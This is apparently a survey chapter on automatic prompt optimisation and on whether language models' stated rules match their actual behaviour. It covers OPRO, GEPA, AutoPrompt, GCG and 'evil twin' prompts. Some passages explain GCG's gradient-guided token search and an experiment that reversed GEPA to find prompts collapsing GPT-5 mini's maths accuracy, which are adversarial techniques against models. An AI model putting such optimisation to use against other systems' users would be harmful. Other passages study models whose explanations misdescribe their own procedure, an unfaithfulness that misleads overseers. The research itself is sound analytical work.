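APE and iPrompt use scores to choose which candidates survive, but don't show those scores to the proposer. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) include the scores in the proposer's prompt. Their method, OPRO, lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, and adds three examples of the task. The prompt ends with a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. At each step, the proposer writes eight new instructions, the target model runs them, and the best go into the list for the next step.

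The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. The search scored instructions on 3.5% of the training problems. It started with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%, and by the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. The best instruction it eventually found was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test problems, against 71.8% for the standard phrase "Let's think step by step".

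The list of past attempts made a large difference. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once instead of building up this list, none beat the starting instruction. Hiding the scores also made the search worse. In APE, most of the benefit came from the first batch, but the tasks were different. The examples in an instruction-induction task contain the rule, so a good proposer can infer it from them. You can't tell from a set of word problems that "Let's do the math!" will help PaLM 2-L, so the search needs the scores to find this out.

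A competent reader learns nothing about arithmetic problems from "take a deep breath." The reader probably learns more about PaLM 2-L, but it is hard to say exactly what, because small changes in wording had large effects on the score. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines that phrase with the standard "think step by step," but scored only 49.4%. Someone who took the standard phrase as a description of how the model works would have predicted a much higher score.

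APE produced its own variant of the standard phrase, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Zhou and colleagues found that it raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%. Yang and colleagues measured 58.8% with it on PaLM 2-L, well below the standard phrase's score.

The style of the winning text also depends on the proposer. For one task, the target had to recommend a film similar to several others. With PaLM 2-L as both proposer and target, OPRO found the three-word prompt "The best film:", which scored 88.4%. GPT-3.5 proposed a long, enthusiastic sentence about finding the perfect recommendation, and that sentence scored 88.0% on the same target. Texts this different cannot both closely describe what the target does, and the scores are no basis for choosing between them.

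On tasks with a more specific rule, the prompts became more informative. One task was to pick the funniest altered version of a film title or artist's name, and OPRO started with no instruction. The first improved prompt was only a request to consider "the following when editing artist or movie names humorously", and it scored 72% on the training examples. By step 18, the prompt included an explanation that such edits change letters or make puns, and it scored 80%. By step 38, it also had examples, such as turning The Police into The Polite, and scored 82%. Most of the gain came from adding the rule.

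Some of the details may be accidental. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the training examples than on test examples. Candidates tended to overfit by similar amounts and kept roughly the same order, so overfitting matters less for choosing a prompt than for describing what the model has learned. Someone reading the prompt can't distinguish a detail that helped only on the training examples from a general rule.

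### ProTeGi: explaining the errors

A score shows that a prompt is bad without showing why. Yang and colleagues tried giving OPRO's proposer examples that earlier prompts had failed on, but the results were about the same as with random examples. They concluded that the errors alone did not give the proposer enough information about their cause.

ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a feedback step to the search. According to Yang and colleagues, who call the method APO, a language model writes feedback on how to change an instruction, and that feedback is used to produce a new one. Pryzant and colleagues compare the feedback to a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights in ordinary training. Their search keeps several leading prompts at each step instead of one, a strategy known as beam search.

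The request for criticism can be simple. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces one from a related method, PE2. The model receives the current prompt and some examples with the wrong and right answers, and is told to "Give a reason why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong."

Suppose the current prompt is "Add an s" and the target model follows it literally, writing "lifes" for "life". A critic could point out that the prompt ignores irregular plurals, and the next version might be "Write the plural, including irregular forms". This is a better description, and it came from an error that a score alone would not have shown. But the method can correct a prompt only when the target makes errors. If the target writes "lives" despite the instruction, as InstructGPT often did, the critic has no error to point to and the wrong rule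 stays. Repeated criticism also tends to make a prompt longer by adding separate clauses for problems that came up during the search.

### GEPA: reflecting on whole transcripts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic more text to read. The method, whose name stands for Genetic-Pareto, can optimise systems in which several prompts work together. For instance, one prompt might be for writing a search query and another for answering a question from the results. A rollout is a single run of the system on an input, together with its evaluation. GEPA keeps the rollout's transcript, including the model's reasoning and any calls to outside tools, rather than reducing the rollout to a number. It also keeps text from the evaluation, such as a compiler's error message.

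The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Split the training data into a feedback set, from which the proposer learns, and a validation set, which is used only for scoring. Put the original system in the pool of candidates and score it on every validation example.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool by the rule described below.
3. Choose one of its prompts to change, taking them in turn. Run the system on a small batch from the feedback set, and collect the transcripts, scores and written feedback.
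4. Give all of this to a language model with the current prompt. The model works out which parts of the prompt contributed to the successes and failures, and writes a new version.
5. Run the changed system on the same batch. If its average score has not improved, discard it. If it has, add it to the pool and score it on every validation example.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the allowance of rollouts runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

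The choice in step 2 keeps the pool diverse. Suppose three candidates have these scores on three validation examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A search that always picked the candidate with the best average would keep working on A. GEPA first finds the best candidates for each example: A for the first, B for the second, and A and C for the third. It then removes C, because A does at least as well on every example and better on one. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier. GEPA picks one at random, weighted by the number of examples on which it is among the best, so A has a two-thirds chance and B has one third. B has a low average, but something in it solves the second example, and its descendants may combine that with other lessons.

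Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with other selection strategies and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Across four tasks, the full method raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by 12.4 points. Always choosing the best candidate raised it by 6.1 points, and beam search, which ProTeGi uses, raised it by 5.1.

They also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an optimiser that selects instructions and demonstrations together, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The table gives averages over six tasks, including answering questions from several documents, following precise instructions and solving competition mathematics.

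| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO (24,000 rollouts per task) | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 rollouts per task on average, mostly for validation. GRPO did better on one task, the AIME mathematics competition, scoring 38% against GEPA's 32%. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have trained with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so GRPO might have improved further with more training. The comparison shows that a prompt can capture a lot from a small number of trials, though it may not hold everything that longer training would put into the weights.

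An optional step, Merge, combines prompts from different branches of the search. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues suspect they used Merge at the wrong point in Qwen3 8B's search.

### From a phrase to a page

GEPA's prompts are much longer and more detailed than "take a deep breath". One system in the study answers questions that require several documents. It searches once, summarises the results, and writes a second query. The original prompt for that query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version fills most of a page. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question and that the second should look for what is missing. It also specifies the form of the query and includes examples. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish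 but the question is about the whole region, the query should ask about the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

This text combines the task's rule, advice on format, worked cases and observations about how the search system behaves. Agrawal and colleagues point out that earlier optimisers' gains came mostly from text that worked like extra examples, while GEPA's prompts often state what to do. GEPA's prompts are longer than APE's instructions but up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's prompts, which contain several full demonstrations.

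The extra detail makes such a prompt more useful to someone who wants to know what the search has learned, but also harder to check. GEPA scores each version as a whole, so if a revision adds five sentences and only one helps, the other four stay too, and the score doesn't show which one helped. The proposer writes all five in the same confident tone, even when one of them explains a failure incorrectly. A six-token prompt from iPrompt may be vague, but it contains little that scoring hasn't tested.

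Some evidence suggests that much of the content of optimised prompts concerns the task and not just the target model. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points. Optimising directly for GPT-4.1 mini raised it by 12.2 points with GEPA and 5.6 with MIPROv2. APE's instructions, by contrast, had lost much of their value when moved between InstructGPT and GPT-3. The two results are not directly comparable, because newer models also follow instructions better, but they fit the idea that prompts transfer when they rely on explicit task knowledge rather than lucky phrasing.

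Even so, capable models respond to wording in ways that the meaning does not explain. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the objective and had GEPA look for prompts that made GPT-5 mini fail at AIME problems while still stating the task correctly. The resulting prompt added trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, though a person comparing the two prompts would have expected almost no difference. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions where its answer should have been.

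## Does the stated rule describe the data or the model's own procedure?

Instruction induction and prompt search usually score an instruction against the correct answers in a dataset, so the highest-scoring instruction describes the dataset. It describes the model's procedure only if the model follows the same rule. A model can instead reach the same answers using a different procedure, or make mistakes that the rule doesn't predict.

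Suppose a model sees two demonstrations, "cat" with "cats" and "dog" with "dogs". When asked for the rule, it replies "add s", but when asked about "box", it answers "boxes". Someone using the stated rule to predict the model's answer would have expected "boxs".

### Fitting the answers or fitting the model

Suppose the same model also writes "lives" for "life" but gets two harder nouns wrong, writing "oxes" for "ox" and "sheeps" for "sheep". The table shows the results when someone follows each of three descriptions exactly for all six nouns.

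| Description | Matches the correct plural | Matches the model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Add s" | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| "Write the correct plural" | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| "Add s, but add es after x and change fe to ves" | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A search that scores against correct answers would pick the second description. To find the third, it has to score against the model's own answers, errors included. The two scores are

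fit to the data(s) = average over x of match(s(x), y)

fit to the model(s) = average over x of match(s(x), M(x))

Here s(x) is the answer a reader gets by applying description s literally to x, y is the correct answer, M(x) is what the model answers without being shown s, and match is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise.

A description fitted to the model can be a bad instruction, since anyone who follows the third description will write "oxes". Fitting to the model also takes more data. If the model is right on 95% of inputs, only about five examples in 100 show how it departs from the correct rule, so the researcher needs unusual inputs on which the candidate descriptions disagree. The researcher also can't use the model itself to apply the description, because its answers may not depend on the wording, as was the case with InstructGPT.

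Test inputs also have to be new. In a small pilot, *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) had language models write corrections to a decision rule from past records. Two models independently left out the same condition. Their corrections fitted every record but gave 1,575 wrong decisions on other possible inputs, and no check against the records could have caught this.

*J-Miner* (2026) comes close to the full remedy, though its rules are logical formulas, not free text. It fits short rules to a fine-tuned classifier's outputs and scores each rule by how often it agrees with them. One rule excludes a positive classification if the text contains "bad" or "worse". The researchers also used the rules to choose words to delete, then checked whether the classifier's output moved in the predicted direction. Choosing deletions this way raised the rate of correct predictions by 6.7 to 21.5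 percentage points across six tasks. One deletion can change several conditions in a rule, so the test shows that the rules pick out relevant text but doesn't isolate the effect of any single condition.

The model may also not be following any short rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models learn logical rules about as well as people do, but raised the possibility that these models compute "complex, ineffable functions" that only approximate the right classification.

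### Following a rule without being able to state it

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) counts an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes what the model does on a wide range of held-out inputs, including unusual ones. This is close to requiring that the explanation fit the model, so a stated rule that differs from the intended one can still be faithful.

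The inputs are strings of five words, and a typical rule is "contains the word 'lizard'". The unusual inputs change a word's spelling, capitals or language, which helps to separate rules that give the same labels on ordinary inputs. For each model, the researchers picked the three kinds of rule on which it classified ordinary inputs best. On these kinds of rule, GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the unusual inputs correctly but stated only 7% of the rules correctly, while GPT-4 stated 72%. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow ten kinds of rule got over 90% of labels right on both ordinary and unusual inputs, but stated none of 200 rules correctly.

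Sherburn and colleagues point out that even perfect classification would not prove that a model uses the intended rule. If the intended rule is "contains 'lizard'", the model could be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never occurs in the tests. Failing to state the intended rule is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the model cannot describe its own procedure, but a hidden exception like this is unlikely to explain why GPT-3 did so much worse than GPT-4.

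### Stating a rule without being able to follow it

The reverse also happens. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), Qiu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose up to five rules for a set of examples. A program applied each rule to the examples and returned the best one to GPT-4 with a list of that rule's mistakes, for up to three rounds. In one set of tasks, MiniSCAN, the model saw 14 commands in made-up words with their translations into colour words, such as "dax" into "RED". GPT-4 wrote its rules as a small grammar, and an ordinary parser applied them.

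The parser, using GPT-4's rules, translated 93% of new commands correctly and solved 85% of tasks completely. When GPT-4 applied the rules itself, it completely solved almost none of the tasks. Answering directly from the examples, it translated 62% of commands correctly but completely solved none of the tasks. So GPT-4 could write a grammar that described the data well, but the grammar was a poor predictor of GPT-4's own translations.

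Qiu and colleagues do not expect a language model to apply a grammar as reliably as a parser, and some of the gap could come from errors in long translations. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) shows how much length matters even for a trivial rule. Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and the prompt told it to assume yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A description of what a model does with short inputs can therefore be wrong for long ones.

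GPT-4's rules also seemed fitted to the examples. It usually revised a rule by adding an exception. For instance, it changed "Remove the value 2" to, in effect, "remove the value 6 if it is there, and otherwise remove the value 2". For puzzles with coloured grids, people wrote rules such as "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", while GPT-4 listed conditions on the values of neighbouring cells. A rule patched this way can match every example and still be of little use for predicting new ones.

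### Answering from nearby examples

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model doesn't use the rule it states, it often gets the right answer by relying on examples close to the new input. The paper's tasks transform short lists of digits. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. A model that had seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] could reach that answer by slightly adjusting the earlier output, without working out the rule.

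The models saw a few examples, then had to state the rule in one test and apply it to a new list in another. With five examples and lists of five digits, Claude 3.5 stated 22% of the rules correctly but transformed 65% of the new lists correctly. GPT-4o scored 35% and 58% on the two tests. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4, which scored 58% and 63%, and in a few settings it disappeared or reversed.

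Li and colleagues considered whether answers are easier to guess than rules. To test this, they changed one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74% on stating rules and by 77% on new inputs, which suggests that both tasks depended on the examples to a similar degree. In another experiment, they added examples one at a time, and the models usually answered a given input correctly before they could state the rule.

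The main evidence for their explanation comes from changing which examples the model sees. They measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference at any position, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] have a distance of 1. The results below are for GPT-4o with five examples, on lists of five digits.

| Examples shown | Accuracy on the new input |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 66% |
| All within distance 1 of the new input | 84% |
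| Differing from it by more than 1 at every position | 49% |

The best results came from examples that were all alike, which are, if anything, worse evidence for a rule than varied ones. This is hard to reconcile with a model that works out the general rule first. Success was also local. After one correct answer, accuracy could exceed 90% on inputs within distance 1, but in one setting it was only about 50% across all possible inputs.

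Still, GPT-4o scored 49% without any close examples, far above what guessing could achieve on lists of digits, so it must also have had another way of finding answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study compares accuracies and does not look inside the models. A model might also use a correct rule but fail to put it into words. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that writing an insight down as a rule discards "subtle but critical details", and that each round of refinement loses more.

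### Later evidence, item by item

Liu and colleagues had four open models state artificial rules about attributes such as temperature. The models also classified new cases as true or false from demonstrations, and the researchers applied each model's stated rule to the same cases. Direct answers were right 67% to 83% of the time and the stated rules 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. These average accuracies can't show whether a stated rule and a direct answer agree on a particular input.

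When a model's direct answer was correct, applying its own stated rule gave a wrong answer 32% to 39% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-72B had 84 such cases, compared with 18 in which the rule gave the right answer and the direct answer was wrong. The models did much better when given the true rule, so a general inability to apply rules does not explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model only to state rules. The share of rules it stated correctly rose from 0% to 96%, but its accuracy at classifying cases directly fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. When they trained it on both tasks together, it stated 97% of the rules and classified 98% of the cases correctly. Its stated rules and its answers then almost always agreed, but that doesn't prove that the model uses the rule it states to produce its answers.

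The gap can be small in stronger models. In the *Owned Edits* pilot, a frontier model decided 347 of 360 difficult cases correctly (96.4%), and its stated rules were 96.9% accurate over all valid inputs. But when the researchers gave it the same input twice, it gave the same answers on the test cases but stated two rules that disagreed on 450 valid inputs. Unless the model's procedure changed between the two calls, at least one of the rules misdescribes it. The pilot used only six calls, so this is more an illustration than a finding.

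Models can also leave out rules that they should have used. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) gave reasoning models a complete set of rules about relations, asked them a question and then asked which rules they had used. The models listed mostly relevant rules but left out many that the answer required, especially when the problem contained more distracting material. They may have taken a shortcut to the answer, or they may have used all the required rules and reported only some of them.

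Some evidence does link stating a rule to performing well. In the text adventure by Zheng and colleagues, models that stated the hidden rule better also played more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across models and tasks (0.85 for people). *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers about images. These results suggest that a stated rule is useful, but they compare models with one another, and a strong model could be good at both stating rules and doing the tasks without using the rules it states.

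### A rule with no right answer

In most of these studies the data follow a true rule, so a model can state the rule correctly by describing the data rather than its own procedure. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, used a task with no correct rule. They took black-and-white line drawings and coloured in anything from none to all of the object. Five models that accept images had to state what share of the object must be red before they would call it red, and then name its colour. Because no threshold is correct for the drawings themselves, a stated threshold can be judged only by whether it describes the model's own colour naming.

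In one example, GPT-5-mini gave 50% as the threshold for calling an object coloured, described an apple as mostly white, and still labelled it red. Its answers broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a well-known colour. All five models labelled most objects as coloured once 20% of the object was filled in with its usual colour. Larger models generally followed their rules more often, and every model followed its rule more often for abstract shapes, which have no usual colour. After the researchers controlled for the amount of ink in the drawings, the difference in rule-following between objects and shapes was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the other four models.

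GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the amount of colour accurately when asked, so misjudging it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5's threshold barely changed as more of the object was coloured in, but Qwen3.5-9B's rose from about 30% to over 60%, so Qwen3.5-9B seems to have made up a rule to suit each picture.

Nemitz and colleagues argue that people do follow their rules. Their 173 participants stated an average threshold of 60% when asked before seeing the pictures and 52% when asked afterwards, but began to call objects coloured at about 33% and 26% respectively. The researchers attribute this gap to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas. People's answers were consistent with the thresholds they actually used more than 80% of the time, though this comparison favours people because it infers the thresholds from their choices. Measured against their stated thresholds,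 people were also often wrong about themselves, with agreement falling to about 30% for half-coloured objects. Unlike the models' errors, theirs were the same for apples and abstract shapes, so a single correction would make their stated rule predict their answers.

### Do instructions and demonstrations work the same way inside?

All the evidence so far concerns outputs. Even when an induced instruction and a set of demonstrations lead to the same answers, the instruction might not describe what the demonstrations do inside the model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares instructions and demonstrations using function vectors, the directions in a model's internal activity that represent a task.

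A prompt for the task of naming a country's capital could give examples, such as Tokyo for Japan and Santiago for Chile, or the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". The method starts from the model's attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations and record each head's average output at the last token.
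2. Shuffle the demonstrations' answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago and the prompt no longer conveys the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and select the 20 with the largest effects.
5. Add up the average outputs of those 20 heads. The sum is the function vector.

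The measure in step 3 is

effect(head) = p(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(right answer, without the replacement)

To test the vector, the researchers add it to the model's activity about a third of the way through its layers, while the model processes a prompt that doesn't convey the task. If the model now names capitals, the vector carries enough information to cause the behaviour.

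Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions from demonstrations, much as in instruction induction, and replaced the shuffled demonstrations with unrelated text. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or demonstrations from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 simple tasks.

But the models relied mostly on different heads for the two kinds of prompt. The top 20 heads for each kind had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama would share fewer than one on average, so four is well above chance, though still a minority. Using both vectors at once usually worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they carry partly different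 information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention.

An instruction can produce the right behaviour through partly different attention heads from the demonstrations it summarises, so its success as a prompt is weak evidence about how the model handled the demonstrations. The instruction may still describe the task correctly in both cases, because different heads can contribute to the same computation. Among the shared heads, activity under the two kinds of prompt was more similar in later layers, which could mean that the processing partly converges. Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed, and they tested only small models on simple tasks.

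### Describing a part of a model

A single component inside a model has no correct answers for a description to fit. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), a method for describing such components. SASC describes text modules, which are anything that takes in text and returns a number, such as a neuron in a language model. It needs only the module's inputs and outputs.

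First, SASC runs short phrases from a large collection of text through the module and finds those with the highest outputs. A helper model, GPT-3 in the main experiments, reads 30 phrases drawn from the top 50 and proposes five explanations, such as "sports". For each one, the helper then writes ten sentences that fit the explanation and ten that do not. SASC runs these new sentences through the module and computes

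score = (average output on related sentences − average output on unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's outputs on the original collection. If sentences about sports average 2.1, unrelated sentences average 0.5 and σ is 0.8, the score is 2. SASC returns the explanation with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules that each respond to a known topic. SASC recovered the right topic for 88% of them, compared with 75% for the helper's summaries without the scoring step. Scoring helped more when the researchers added noise to the outputs that the summaries relied on, with 68% correct with scoring and 46% without. Some wrong answers were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for a module that responded to derogatory text. Others were too vague to be useful, such as "language" for a module that responded to ungrammatical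 text.

They also applied SASC to patterns of activity that people had already labelled in BERT, an older language model from Google. SASC's explanations scored higher than the human labels 61% of the time, but this comparison favours SASC because it picks its explanations by the same score. They separately checked SASC's explanations of the patterns most useful for sorting news stories by topic, and 96% were relevant to that task. For sorting tweets by emotion, the figure was 35%.

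Testing on new sentences protects SASC against an explanation that fits only the phrases used to produce it. But the score measures only whether related text raises the module's output, so it doesn't show when an explanation is too narrow. If a module responds to all animals, the explanation "dogs" will still score well, because sentences about dogs raise the output and neutral sentences do not. Sentences about cats would reveal the mistake, but scoring "dogs" doesn't require any.

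## Does a prompt that works have to describe the task?

A prompt search keeps whatever text scores well, so the winning prompt may not describe the task. Researchers have repeatedly found other kinds of text that score as well as a description. Some are strings of word fragments. Others are fluent paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as the ones about lighthouse keepers or burning scrolls that a search found for mathematics problems.

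### Swapping tokens by gradient

AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) starts from a string of tokens and swaps them one at a time. It uses the model's gradients to decide which swaps to try, instead of asking a language model to write candidates.

A gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in a number, but a token can't change by a small amount. The way around this is to represent the token at each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The gradient then also has one entry per vocabulary token, and the difference between two entries estimates the effect of a swap. For a token v that replaces u at position i:

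estimated change in loss = g_i(v) − g_i(u)

Computing the gradient once gives this estimate for every possible swap. Meta's OPT models have a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so a five-token prompt has about 250,000 possible swaps. Running the model on each would take far too long.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, set out the steps of GCG, a later optimiser that works in much the same way.

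1. Compute the loss of the current string and its gradient.
2. For each position, list the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Make a batch of new strings, each with one token swapped for a random choice from these lists.
4. Run the model on every new string and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps or until the loss stops falling.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient estimates are accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose the loss is 3.0 and the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.9 from inserting "region" and 0.7 from inserting "rough". The actual losses might be 2.8 with "region" and 2.5 with "rough", in which case the program keeps "rough".

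This procedure does not favour readable strings. Very few five-token strings are English, so even if an English phrase is much more likely to work than a random string, the best string is probably not English. The search also changes one token at a time, and turning one sensible sentence into another this way usually produces nonsense in between.

### How models process the noise

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared AutoPrompt's strings with prompts written by people. They chose tasks in which the model has to retrieve a fact, such as the continent a place belongs to, because the prompt then has to specify the relation between the place and the answer. An instruction to translate or summarise only has to name a familiar operation. For the continent task on OPT-1.3B, AutoPrompt found the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" to put after the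 place's name, and this worked better than reasonable human wordings such as "belongs to the continent of".

Across 24 such tasks, AutoPrompt's strings averaged 46.1% accuracy on this model, while the human prompts averaged 28.8%. The comparison favours AutoPrompt because it had up to 1,000 training examples per task, whereas the human prompts were ordinary paraphrases not tuned to the model. But the strings clearly contain something useful. The one legible word in the continent string is the name of a continent, so it may hint at the kind of answer required.

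The model assigns very low probability to AutoPrompt's prompts. Their perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) was about 30,000, compared with about 400 for the human prompts. Kervadec and colleagues also recorded which units became active in the model's feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units ranged from 33 to 66 for two prompts of the same type and from 13 to 26 for prompts of different types.

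The correlations in the study suggest that an analyst can't translate such a string by finding the English sentence closest to it. When two human prompts had similar internal representations at the input, they also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.58. For pairs of a human prompt and an AutoPrompt string, the correlation was only 0.18.

AutoPrompt looks for correct answers. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed and a larger group looked instead for a string that reproduces what a model does after some other prompt. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, restate the method. It samples n continuations d₁ to d_n from the model after the original prompt p*, then uses GCG to find a string p that makes those continuations as likely as possible. The quantity to minimise is

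d(p*, p) = (1/n) × sum over i of [log P(d_i | p*) − log P(d_i | p)]

If a continuation has a log-probability of −20 after the original prompt and −23 after the candidate, it adds 3 to the sum. A small distance means the two prompts have almost the same effect on the model. An evil twin, like the string of junk in the council example, is therefore fitted to the model's own behaviour, including its errors.

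Melamed and colleagues made such twins for 17 open models and for a small model of their own, which they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. In the small model, a sentence about Tom playing in the grass had a twin that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. To see which tokens mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured the change with the same distance. Removing the full stop gave a distance of 16.2, removing "Bee" 2.8 and removing "dancers" 0.7. Most of the other tokens had little effect.

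Ordinary sentences show a similar pattern, since removing the full stop from the original sentence gave 14.8. The last token strongly influences what a model writes next, whatever comes before it. The twins differed more clearly in their words, which were rarer in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned less about rare tokens, which could make those tokens respond more strongly to the search.

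A twin can contain words that hint at the task. For example, a twin of a request to construct a web address for a book site contains "books", "gateway" and "URL". A reader could guess the topic from these words, but not that the model should invent an address.

Kervadec and colleagues suspected that models process such strings through a separate pathway. Melamed and colleagues later found mixed support for this. A simple classifier could tell twins from ordinary prompts using only a few of the model's internal activations. But in most layers, setting those activations to zero changed the model's predictions about as much for ordinary prompts as for twins, so they don't seem to matter more for one kind of prompt than for the other.

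### What fluency costs

A search can also include readability in its objective. However, Kervadec and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues in which making machine-generated prompts more like natural language lowered their performance.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that a search for the text most likely to produce a given answer is an ill-posed problem, because it leaves out how likely the text itself is. For an answer a and a question q, Bayes' rule gives

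P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

GCG maximises only the first factor. Taking negative logarithms of both gives the loss

L(q) = −log P(a | q) − log P(q)

Suppose a garbled string gives the answer a probability of 0.9 but has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ as text. A plain question gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and has a probability of 10⁻¹² as text. The first term alone favours the garbled string, which scores 0.1 to the plain question's 1.2 (lower is better). With both terms, the plain question has the lower score, 28.8 compared with 115.2 for the garbled string.

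Their method, BayesPrompt, draws samples from this distribution instead of looking only for its peak. It starts with a question written by a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to produce text backwards, from the answer to the question. At each step, it proposes replacing, deleting or inserting a token or two. It then accepts the new question q′ with probability

min(1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′ | q)])

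P(a, q) is the joint probability of the answer and question, and Q(q′ | q) is the chance of proposing q′ from q. The Q terms correct for edits that are easier to propose in one direction than the other. Because the method sometimes accepts a worse question, repeated runs give a range of possible questions for an answer.

On a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 371 question-answer pairs, GCG's strings usually made the answer more likely than the original question did, but they were gibberish. BayesPrompt's questions made the answer slightly less likely than the original did, but they were the most fluent of any method's. A language model judge preferred them for plausibility in 329 of the 371 cases.

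The fluency term does not explain all of this improvement. GCG with the same term still produced text such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" when it started from random tokens. When it started from the backwards model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on both measures, though the judge saw only the versions with random starts. Much of the readability therefore seems to come from starting with a sentence.

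Fluent questions were also often the wrong ones, because the second term in the loss measures how natural a text is, and a natural text can still be about something else. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the original question asked who had won a particular Grand Prix. BayesPrompt recovered "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". That question did produce Vettel's name, but many others would too, so a single answer is little evidence of which question led to it. Nando Tezoh and colleagues note that the work on evil twins had the same problem when a fluency term produced fluent prompts unlike the original.

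### Instructions for the wrong task

People can also deliberately write prompts that are readable but wrong. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, did this for one task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories before running any of them, so that they could not pick the ones that suited their argument.

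| Category | Example of the text added to the two sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A warning not to boil bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

The models were given 4 to 256 labelled examples in the chosen template. Most were fine-tuned on these examples, but GPT-3 received them in the prompt. If the models used the template as a person uses an instruction, a good instruction should have helped them learn faster than a remark about fish stock.

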